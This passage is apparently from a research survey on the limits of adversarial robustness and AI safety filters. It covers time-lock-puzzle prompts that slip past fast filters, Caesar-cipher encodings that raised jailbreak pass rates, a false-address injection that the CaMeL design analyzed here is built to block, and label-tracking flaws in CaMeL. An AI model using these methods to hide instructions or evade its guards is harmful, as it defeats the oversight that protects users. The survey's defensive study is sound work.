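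Rounding followed by a classifier still divides the original cube into labeled regions, so the theorem covers the combination. The paper mentions rounding as a possible escape because it might reduce the dimension of the data, but rounding would escape the theorem only if it also restricted the attacker's inputs.

A classifier that may answer "don't know" is a more promising exception. It can give real labels to a tiny part of the cube and answer "don't know" everywhere else. An attacker can still push an ordinary image into the "don't know" region, but a safety filter can often tolerate that failure, since it means refusing a harmless input. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can do the reverse and move a refused input into the small labeled region.

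Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, do assume a kind of continuity, but they assume it of the data. In their model, a generator turns d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label an attacker can alter with a change of at most η is at least

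1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L = 1 and a typical image has a length of about √d, a change of size 2L is 20% of the image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. Adding jumps to the classifier doesn't change how the images are generated.

Fawzi and colleagues also calculate how much robustness one component, which can itself be discontinuous, might add. The component replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and the original classifier then labels that image, much as Defense-GAN tried to do. Fooling this combination takes a change at least half as large as the smallest change that fools the original classifier and still gives an image the generator can produce. But the 83% limit already holds for changes between the generator's images, so this component can't overcome it.

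### Whether real data are spread out

Real data may not meet these assumptions. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices. If the classes occupy small regions with wide gaps between them, a robust classifier can exist.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps in four sets of images, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet categories. They measured each gap as the largest change to any one pixel value and left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

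| Images | Closest test and training images with different labels | Closest training images with different labels | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no errors under any change of up to r. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others, so a change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the maximum change usually allowed. This classifier jumps only where its answer switches from one label to another.

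The gaps between sampled images are weaker evidence that classes are separated than they seem, because random points in high dimensions are far apart even when their classes touch. Suppose the label of a 10,000-bit string records whether more than half of its bits are ones. Flipping about 130 bits is then enough to change the correct label of 99% of strings. Yet in a sample of 50,000 training strings and 10,000 test strings, even the closest pair with different labels would probably differ in about 4,700 bits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the full distributions. Their result shows that a classifier could be robust on these test sets, but constructing the classifier in their proof requires knowing where every class lies.

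In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a classifier withstands changes of Euclidean length ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, exp(−nε) is about 10⁻¹³³. Small regions alone don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might share the same region, but small regions that are also well separated do. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images probably are confined to small volumes, since people recognize them robustly. Such confinement is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which guarantee nothing when U is large enough.

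Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They filled out the classes with up to 100 altered copies of each original, drew a box around all the images of a class and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Even at λ = 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing until the average squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.25, which is enough for an attacker to turn every image gray. The boxes may be too small because of the altered copies, but the theorem is very far from covering small changes.

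Concentration therefore doesn't explain why current image classifiers fail so easily. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the best robust models of the time were far less robust than the limit implied by concentration would allow.

However, attacks get easier as resolution increases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the seed images. For a classifier built on the image model CLIP, this fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.17 × 10⁻⁶ at 400 × 400. With JPEG compression, which involves rounding, applied before the classifier, it fell from 2.11 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.32 × 10⁻⁶. The cause may lie in the networks, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the question open. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by repeating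 each pixel. This provably doesn't change the limit on the average squared change, but ordinary networks still became easier to fool.

### A robust rule that nobody can learn

A perfectly robust defense built from hard thresholds can exist even though the defender is unable to obtain it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed data for which this happens. Every feature of an input except the last is randomly −1 or +1, and a fixed rule φ determines the label from these features. The last feature also reveals the label, because it is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other.

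An ordinary learner can classify every input correctly from the sign of the last feature alone, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to ignore it, restore the other features to −1 or +1 with a threshold, and apply φ. The threshold removes every change smaller than 1, so this classifier is always right. But φ is hard to learn because Prach and Lampert choose it at random from all possible rules.

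Suppose there are 27 features and a million training examples. The first 26 features have about 67 million combinations, so the examples cover at most 1.5% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations.

In the binary data that Schmidt and colleagues studied, by contrast, a threshold removed the need for extra examples because the rule behind the data was simple. Real tasks also have far more structure than a random φ. Still, Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably made models more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a shortage of data seems to be a real but much milder obstacle there.

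### Filters that run faster than the model

For prompts to a language model, a complete wrapper exists but may be impossible to compute in the time available. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, proved a version of this for every fast filter, continuous or discontinuous. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but cannot be solved without a long computation.

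The best-known design starts with a number and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N, a product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, if N = 7 × 11 = 77, squaring 2 ten times means computing 2 to the power 1,024. The creator can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. The final number can serve as the key to an encrypted message.

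The attack on the filter has four steps:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that looks like a string of random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose its words. The attacker gives it the puzzle instead, and it produces a prompt that looks innocent.
3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. If it refused these prompts noticeably more often than innocent ones, it would be a fast way to tell puzzles from random bits, which the assumption rules out. A filter that accepts innocent prompts must therefore accept nearly all of these too.
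4. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

The filter is vulnerable because it runs quickly, which leaves it unable to do a computation that the model can do. A hard threshold at the end of the filter doesn't help, since it can act only on what the filter has already computed. With as much time as the model, the filter could solve the puzzle and read the instruction. But according to Ball and colleagues, real filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, to save money and avoid delays. One of the larger ones, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters.

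The theorem shows only that some models can't be protected this way. Ball and colleagues construct a model with a mode for unlocking puzzles. They don't prove that any deployed model has such a mode. Any user who can create the puzzles can trigger it without sharing a secret with the model. The result therefore matters most to an outside regulator who wants one filter that works for every model without seeing the weights. A developer might be able to rule out such a mode.

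A similar result has been proved for filters that rewrite prompts, but it covers only rewrites that preserve a certain kind of watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the text. It doesn't rule out replacing a suspicious prompt with a fixed harmless one, which destroys the watermark, but the filter still has to identify suspicious prompts.

Ball and colleagues' result for output filters holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. But it assumes the harm is one that neither the filter nor the model can detect in the time it has, such as the long-term effects of a business plan. When harm is easy to detect, they say, an output filter is trivial to build.

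In their experiments, encoding 1,097 known attack prompts with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, raised the share that passed Llama Guard 2 from 34% to 88% and the share that passed another filter, ShieldGemma, from 79% to 92%. These filters failed for a different reason from the one in the theorem. Undoing a Caesar cipher takes almost no computation, so a small filter has enough time to do it but has not learned how. A filter could also reject text that looks encoded, whereas the prompts in the theorem look ordinary.

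### Undecidability and incompleteness

Arguments from computability theory don't depend on continuity. In *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge text by its meaning. According to this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program that runs another program P and then deletes the user's files does harm only if P eventually stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every P.

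Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, which have bounded inputs and limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly, whether safe or harmful. A hard filter can still block every harmful program by refusing any program it can't verify, but it will also refuse many safe ones.

Their second theorem covers outputs of bounded length. It assumes that a user can have the model encode its answer with any reversible code, and that the filter has no access to the code. For any permitted text p and any forbidden text q, some code turns q into p, so p might be a disguised q and the filter has to forbid it. The filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

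This proves less than it seems to, because a code that turns a bomb recipe into "hello" has to contain the recipe, so the user learns nothing new from the "hello". Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know the possible outputs in advance and would have to use general-purpose encryption. Encrypted text often looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse. Glukhov and colleagues recommend rules about the form of the text, such as a ban on a particular pattern, because a program can check these exactly. But an attacker can still get around an exact rule by asking for individually harmless parts of a piece of ransomware in separate conversations and then assembling them.

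In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to adversarial prompts and concludes that no robust guardrails exist. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, in which every checker misses some truth. The argument doesn't depend on whether a guardrail is continuous. But it can't apply to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, since no harmful prompt gets past it. It also doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a gap, or how much damage the gap would allow.

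The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). In NIST's announcement, Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. That may be sensible policy, but it depends on the cost of attacks, which the incompleteness theorem does not estimate.

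## Hard rules around language models

The discontinuous wrapper on the line from 0 to 1 satisfies the trilemma because it compares the true unsafe score, f(x), with the limit τ. A deployed filter has no access to f, so its developers train a model to estimate the score, and the filter compares the estimate with a threshold. The filter still jumps, so the trilemma doesn't apply to it, but the jump may be in the wrong place. Some rules for AI agents, such as a rule that a new password must come from the user, avoid this problem because a program can check them without estimating anything.

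### A threshold on an estimate

Let τ = 0.5, and suppose that the estimate g(x) is always within 0.1 of f(x). If the filter blocks every prompt with g(x) of 0.5 or more, an unsafe prompt with f = 0.58 and g = 0.49 gets through. To be sure of blocking every unsafe prompt, the designer has to lower the threshold to 0.4. The filter then also blocks some safe prompts, such as one with f = 0.33 and g = 0.41.

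If the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the errors evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold on g | Unsafe prompts that pass | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% |

A filter of this kind loses either completeness or utility preservation if it misclassifies even one prompt. Giving up continuity therefore makes both possible, but only if the designer's estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold for every prompt.

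Errors of at most 0.1 would still be tolerable. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if two scores never differ by more than ε, they can disagree about which prompts are safe only where the score f is within ε of the threshold τ. They use this to argue that weaknesses survive fine-tuning, but the result also limits the damage a wrong estimate can do. With τ at 0.5, no prompt with f above 0.6 could pass, and the designer could choose τ so that prompts scoring up to 0.1 above it are still fairly harmless. But the error limit has to hold for every prompt, including those an attacker designs, and a small average error on test prompts doesn't establish this.

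A guard's decision jumps at a threshold, but its score is usually continuous, which is why *Formal Framework* calls such systems "effectively continuous". Because of this continuity, if an unsafe input scores well below the threshold, inputs close enough to it also pass, so a successful attack can still work if the input changes slightly.

### Guard classifiers in use

Anthropic has published detailed tests of guards that apply a threshold to a learned score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated example conversations from the list, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's input. The other reads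 the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The main goal was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed harmful answers to nearly all questions in some field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

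Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* reports that the prototype refused many harmless requests. An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, which the company later acknowledged in *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

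*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the original design with three successors. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
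| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system begins with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of values from inside the protected model. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then applies its threshold to a weighted average of the two scores. This needs only 3.5% as much extra computation as the original design. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got all eight questions answered at half the normal detail.

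These results are good, but they don't show that the final system is safer than its predecessors. At the original design's rate, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. And the cryptographic limit of Ball and colleagues applies to a guard that runs much faster than the model it protects.

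A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and some of those queries may have been harmful. Most people never ask about weapons, so the false refusals probably fall mainly on people whose work is close to prohibited topics, such as chemists. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figures.

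### Choosing the threshold

For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in the public WildChat collection. The position of the jump therefore depended on how many refusals the developers would accept, not on where answers become dangerous.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explains why a designer can do little else. If the guard's decisions don't affect which requests arrive, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best rule is to compute how much more likely the evidence is for a violation than for a harmless request, and to block the request when this ratio exceeds a threshold. (Ties may require a random choice.) For any given share of missed violations, no other rule using the same evidence refuses fewer harmless requests. A hard threshold is the best way to act on a score, but it can't add information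 that the score lacks.

Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a calibration procedure meant to keep misses below 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. With a target of 5%, the procedure blocked every instruction for all 23 judges. We can learn little about the judges from this result, because the usual form of the procedure needs at least 19 malicious examples to certify a 5% miss rate, and Ray calibrated on only half of the 35.

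The calibration also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. In Ray's tests, adding one fixed string of 16 tokens to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks were even more effective against most of the language-model defenses they tested.

Guards can also prevent agents from finishing their work. Ray ran an agent 949 times under attack, with and without a judge that could block its actions. The stricter of two judges reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The other judge blocked 12% of calls and allowed 30 attacks. In another 389 paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when the stricter judge was present. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so a judge's accuracy on recorded examples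 doesn't determine how safe the whole system is.

*CT0* (2026) reports a similar loss with one learned guard, which cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 but also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Large losses aren't inevitable, since another guard let only 2 attacks succeed and reduced the number of completed harmless tasks by one. A third guard searched for fixed text patterns. It stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. A program can apply such a rule exactly, but the rule concerns wording, which an attacker can change. The test used only two fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how well the patterns would stop others.

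### Rules about actions

Ray uses the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

- Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn permission.

A program can enforce the transfer limit by adding up the payments. If the limit is $100 and the assistant has already sent a recipient $70, the program allows another $30.00 but blocks $30.01. Attackers may know exactly where this rule jumps from allowing to blocking, but that doesn't help them send more than $100. A program can just as easily check whether permission has been withdrawn. The rule about personal data is harder to check because a person or a model has to judge what a text contains, and a trained model makes mistakes.

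Ray's main theorem describes what a gate can enforce if the facts it receives are correct. A gate is a program that sees each proposed action before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. Ideally, it would stop every violation and never interfere with a series of actions that complies with the policy. Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Every violation happens at some definite action, and nothing done later can undo it.
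2. The gate can work out, from the actions so far and the facts available to it, whether the next action would be a violation.

If both conditions hold, the gate keeps a record of past actions and blocks any action that would complete a violation. The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it may interfere with an agent that would have complied. No gate of this kind can enforce the rule perfectly, however abruptly it switches between allowing and blocking.

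Exact rules can still be hard to analyze. Ray proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. An algorithm can always answer this question for a more limited rule language, which still covers daily limits, quotas and withdrawn permissions.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used exact rules against prompt injection in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, controls which data an agent may pass to which tool. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends Bob a message about a meeting:

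1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the chat, and writes a short program. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message to it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A "quarantined" language model, which can't call any tools, reads the chat and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
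5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker has posted a hostile message in the channel. The message may trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. It can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the chat. The false address carries a label showing that it came from an untrusted source, so a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients will block any message to that address.

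The policy checks the label and ignores the text, so it doesn't need to estimate meaning. As long as the attacker can't alter the source, the label stays the same however much the wording changes, and the policy receives the same input. Rounding does something similar for nearly black or white pixels, but only when the attacker's changes are small.

The same policy blocks the message when the address really is Bob's, since that address comes from the chat too.

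### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

CaMeL's protection depends on the program, the policies and the interpreter. When Garby, Gordon and Sands switched the policies off in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), they found a weakness in the program. Asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that performed whatever actions the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could choose those actions, even though the privileged model never read the file.

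Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "true" and then changes it to "false" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the flag labeled public. A later step can send an email if the flag is still "true", which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also treated untrusted values as trusted once they were inserted into a piece of text.

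These are errors in a particular program, not limits on exact rules. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that secret values can't influence public results, except through whether a program finishes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of CaMeL's difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make information flow hard to analyze.

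Even a perfect interpreter can't prevent several kinds of harm. The quarantined model can still return a false summary, which may mislead the user. Labels also can't stop a user who asks how to make a weapon, because the harm lies in what the answer means. CaMeL therefore can't replace a guard such as Constitutional Classifiers.

A rule about sources also can't distinguish a genuine document from a forged one if both arrive by the same route. Garby and colleagues tested their own agent, Randori, in 1,296 runs under attack. Only two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Garby and colleagues call such cases "the semantic limit of information-flow defences".

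CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can also miss a harmful sequence of calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. In one, the agent disconnects a computer before anyone approves it, and in another it opens a ticket and never resolves it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of these plans, which is unsurprising because the team chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. Their system, CaMeLoT, caught all seven by checking the whole program before it runs.

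CaMeLoT can thus enforce a rule that every ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on, even though Ray's theorem rules this out for a gate. It can do so because it has the complete program from the start, whereas a gate receives the actions one at a time. However, it may reject some safe plans because it checks every path through a simplified model of the program.

### The cost in completed tasks

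Three groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, used all 97 tasks, as did Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues. Garby and colleagues used the 16 banking tasks and ran each one three times with each of two language models.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *CaMeLoT* | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
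| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 18 of 48 with either model | 0 of 588 finished runs |

The results vary because the groups used different language models and adapted the software differently. The rules caused only some of the failures. In the *CaMeLoT* test, 22 tasks failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and a better model would probably have completed some of them. Both systems blocked another 17 for breaking a policy.

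Garby and colleagues also tested CaMeL with the policies switched off. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. In this test, separating the model that plans from the model that reads stopped more than 99% of attacks. Adding the policies stopped the rest but also eliminated almost half of the completed runs. This comparison probably undervalues the policies, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would concentrate on attacks that the separation doesn't stop.

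The loss also occurs in TypeGuard, a system with similar rules that Garby and colleagues cite. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks in the test's workplace-chat section without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers observed that many of the tasks need data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow.

Randori recovers some of these tasks by letting the program declare that a particular untrusted value is acceptable. The privileged model has to write this exception before the program reads any outside data. With one language model, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with such exceptions and 30 without them, and with another it completed 31 and 26. The uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way, so these differences alone are weak evidence. But three of the banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file,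 which is impossible without an exception.

CaMeL also takes more preparation than an ordinary agent. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the tool descriptions must specify the format of every result, because the privileged model writes code to process results it hasn't seen. The paper treats this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

### Whether strict rules must block legitimate work

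*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. Its example is an email requesting a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores everything outside text says will also ignore genuine approvals, but if it believes such statements, an attacker can invent one.

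The proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the approval is real and the agent should pay, while in the other, an attacker has made the approval up. Because the information is the same, the agent pays with the same probability, p, in both situations. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that pays 30% of the time carries out 30% of the attacks and blocks 70% of the legitimate refunds.

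The proof covers every policy, including discontinuous and random ones. A discontinuous policy can separate two extremely close inputs, but not two identical ones.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that every system has one, and that better verification can remove it. Suppose that department heads record their approvals in a database that nobody else can change. An agent with a hard rule to pay only if the database shows an approval will then pay every approved refund and no invented ones, because it has the evidence it needs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each method of verification covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. They expect the problem to grow as agents become more independent, which is plausible, but they don't measure how often it occurs now.

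The theorem also weights the two errors equally, but an operator doesn't have to. An employee can resubmit a refund request that the agent refused, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. Blocking is often the better choice when an action is irreversible and the agent can't verify the claim behind it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that learned defenses struggle to detect false claims of permission. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to reply or was neutral. Two classifiers designed to detect prompt injections scored the deceptive email higher than a neutral one 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because the classifiers saw only the email, and whether the assistant may reply depends on what the user has asked for.

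The language models in the next experiment did receive the user's request, but they often sent a reply when the user had asked only for a summary or something similar. Llama-3.3-70B did this about half the time, with either version of the email. SecAlign-70B, a version of that model trained to resist prompt injection, did it 85–88% of the time.

A hard rule would do much better on those requests. Summarizing email requires no sending, so a correct CaMeL program would contain no instruction to send anything, and no email could add one. But some users in the experiment asked the assistant to confirm receipt of finalized contracts. To do that, the assistant has to work out from the emails which contracts are final, which it can't tell from a label showing where an email came from. The banking task on which Randori failed has the same difficulty. An agent allowed to act on the file will pay a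 forged invoice as readily as a real one, and forbidding it to act on the file blocks both payments.

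## When hiding a weakness is itself protection

Anyone who tries every key can eventually break a cipher whose key is much shorter than the message. The cipher is still useful because the search takes too long. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying a trillion of them per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A discontinuous defense could be useful for the same reason, even if adversarial examples existed, as long as no attacker could feasibly find them.

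Modern cryptography sets a high standard for such claims, which gives a test for defenses:

1. The designer names a problem that researchers believe to be hard and proves that a successful attacker could solve it.
2. The designer states how much computation the attacker may use.
3. The design is public, except for a key.

The third condition is Kerckhoffs' principle, which *The Taboo Trap* (2018) traces to 1883. Carlini and colleagues add that the key must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that attackers must not be able to work it out by querying the system. For example, a fixed random vector added to a network's output is a bad secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

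### Signing the input

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that uses digital signatures to meet all three conditions. The holder of a private key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, signing a new message is infeasible.

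The construction starts with any classifier h that small changes can fool. Let α be its error rate on unaltered inputs.

1. For each input x, whoever produces the data generates a new pair of keys, signs x and attaches the signature.
2. They also attach the public key, written in an error-correcting code. The code has enough redundancy for a program to recover the key even if an attacker changes a fixed share of its bits.
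3. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier answers h(x). Otherwise it reports tampering, and the attack has failed.

Suppose the signature has 500 bits, the encoded key has 10,000, and the code can correct 1,000 errors. The attacker may change up to 1,000 bits, and changing 20 bits of x is enough to fool h. An attacker with unlimited computing power can change those 20 bits and try every possible signature until one is valid. The resulting input differs from the original in at most 520 bits, so adversarial examples exist within the budget.

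An attacker with realistic computing power can't find these adversarial changes. The answer changes only if x does, and the attacker would then have to forge a valid signature for the new x. The attacker could instead sign the new x with their own key, but substituting that key would take more than 1,000 changes. Garg and colleagues prove that such an attacker's success rate exceeds α by at most a negligible amount. The proof covers every attacker whose computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and it assumes that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to reverse.

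Changing one bit of x turns this classifier's answer into a rejection, but its protection comes from the signature, not from this abruptness. If we replaced the signature with a checksum that anyone can compute, the classifier would be just as abrupt, but an attacker could change x and recompute the checksum.

The setting is artificial because someone honest has to sign x before the attacker can alter it. A camera could sign its photographs, which would expose later changes to the file but not a sticker put on a stop sign before it was photographed. Signatures don't help against a user who writes a harmful prompt, since that user can sign it. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as recompressing a photograph.

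Garg and colleagues give a second construction for classifiers that must always answer. Its correct label depends on whether the original input came with a valid signature, so the task itself is to check signatures. They leave open whether computational hardness can protect natural tasks such as image classification.

### What a claim of hardness implies

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If attackers with limited computing power succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones, then, under mild conditions, one can generate puzzles that have solutions but that no efficient program can solve.

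The proof turns the attacker's task into a puzzle by writing a logical formula whose solutions are the permitted changes that fool a given classifier on a given input. If such changes often exist but efficient programs usually can't find them, the formulas are hard to solve, and combining many of them makes the puzzles reliably hard. A designer who claims that failures exist but no efficient attacker can find them is therefore claiming to have a source of hard puzzles, which would imply that P ≠ NP. The theorem is about inputs of growing length, so a network for images of one fixed size could still take a lot of computation to attack without implying that such puzzles exist or that P ≠ NP.

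Hardness can also work against the defender. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) study tasks where a fast, robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. In an earlier example that they build on, the first bit of each input gives the label. The remaining bits are random for one class and come from a pseudorandom generator for the other. A learner can read the label from the first bit, but once an attacker sets that bit to 0, the learner has to distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones, which is infeasible without secret information about the generator.

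Degwekar and colleagues prove that every task of this kind yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of secret-key cryptography. They call this a win-win result, because either defenders can learn robust classifiers efficiently or cryptographers gain a new tool. They would be very surprised if natural image tasks yielded cryptography, so they suggest that efficient learning methods exist but nobody has found them yet. If they are right, it would also be surprising if an image classifier's failures were cryptographically hard to find. The record of broken defenses also suggests that attackers can usually find these failures.

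Attackers can use cryptography too, as with the time-lock puzzles that defeat fast filters. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task in which each input contains its label in both plain and encrypted form. The attacker replaces the plain copy with a random bit. A defender who can't decrypt the other copy can't detect the substitution or do better than guessing the label.

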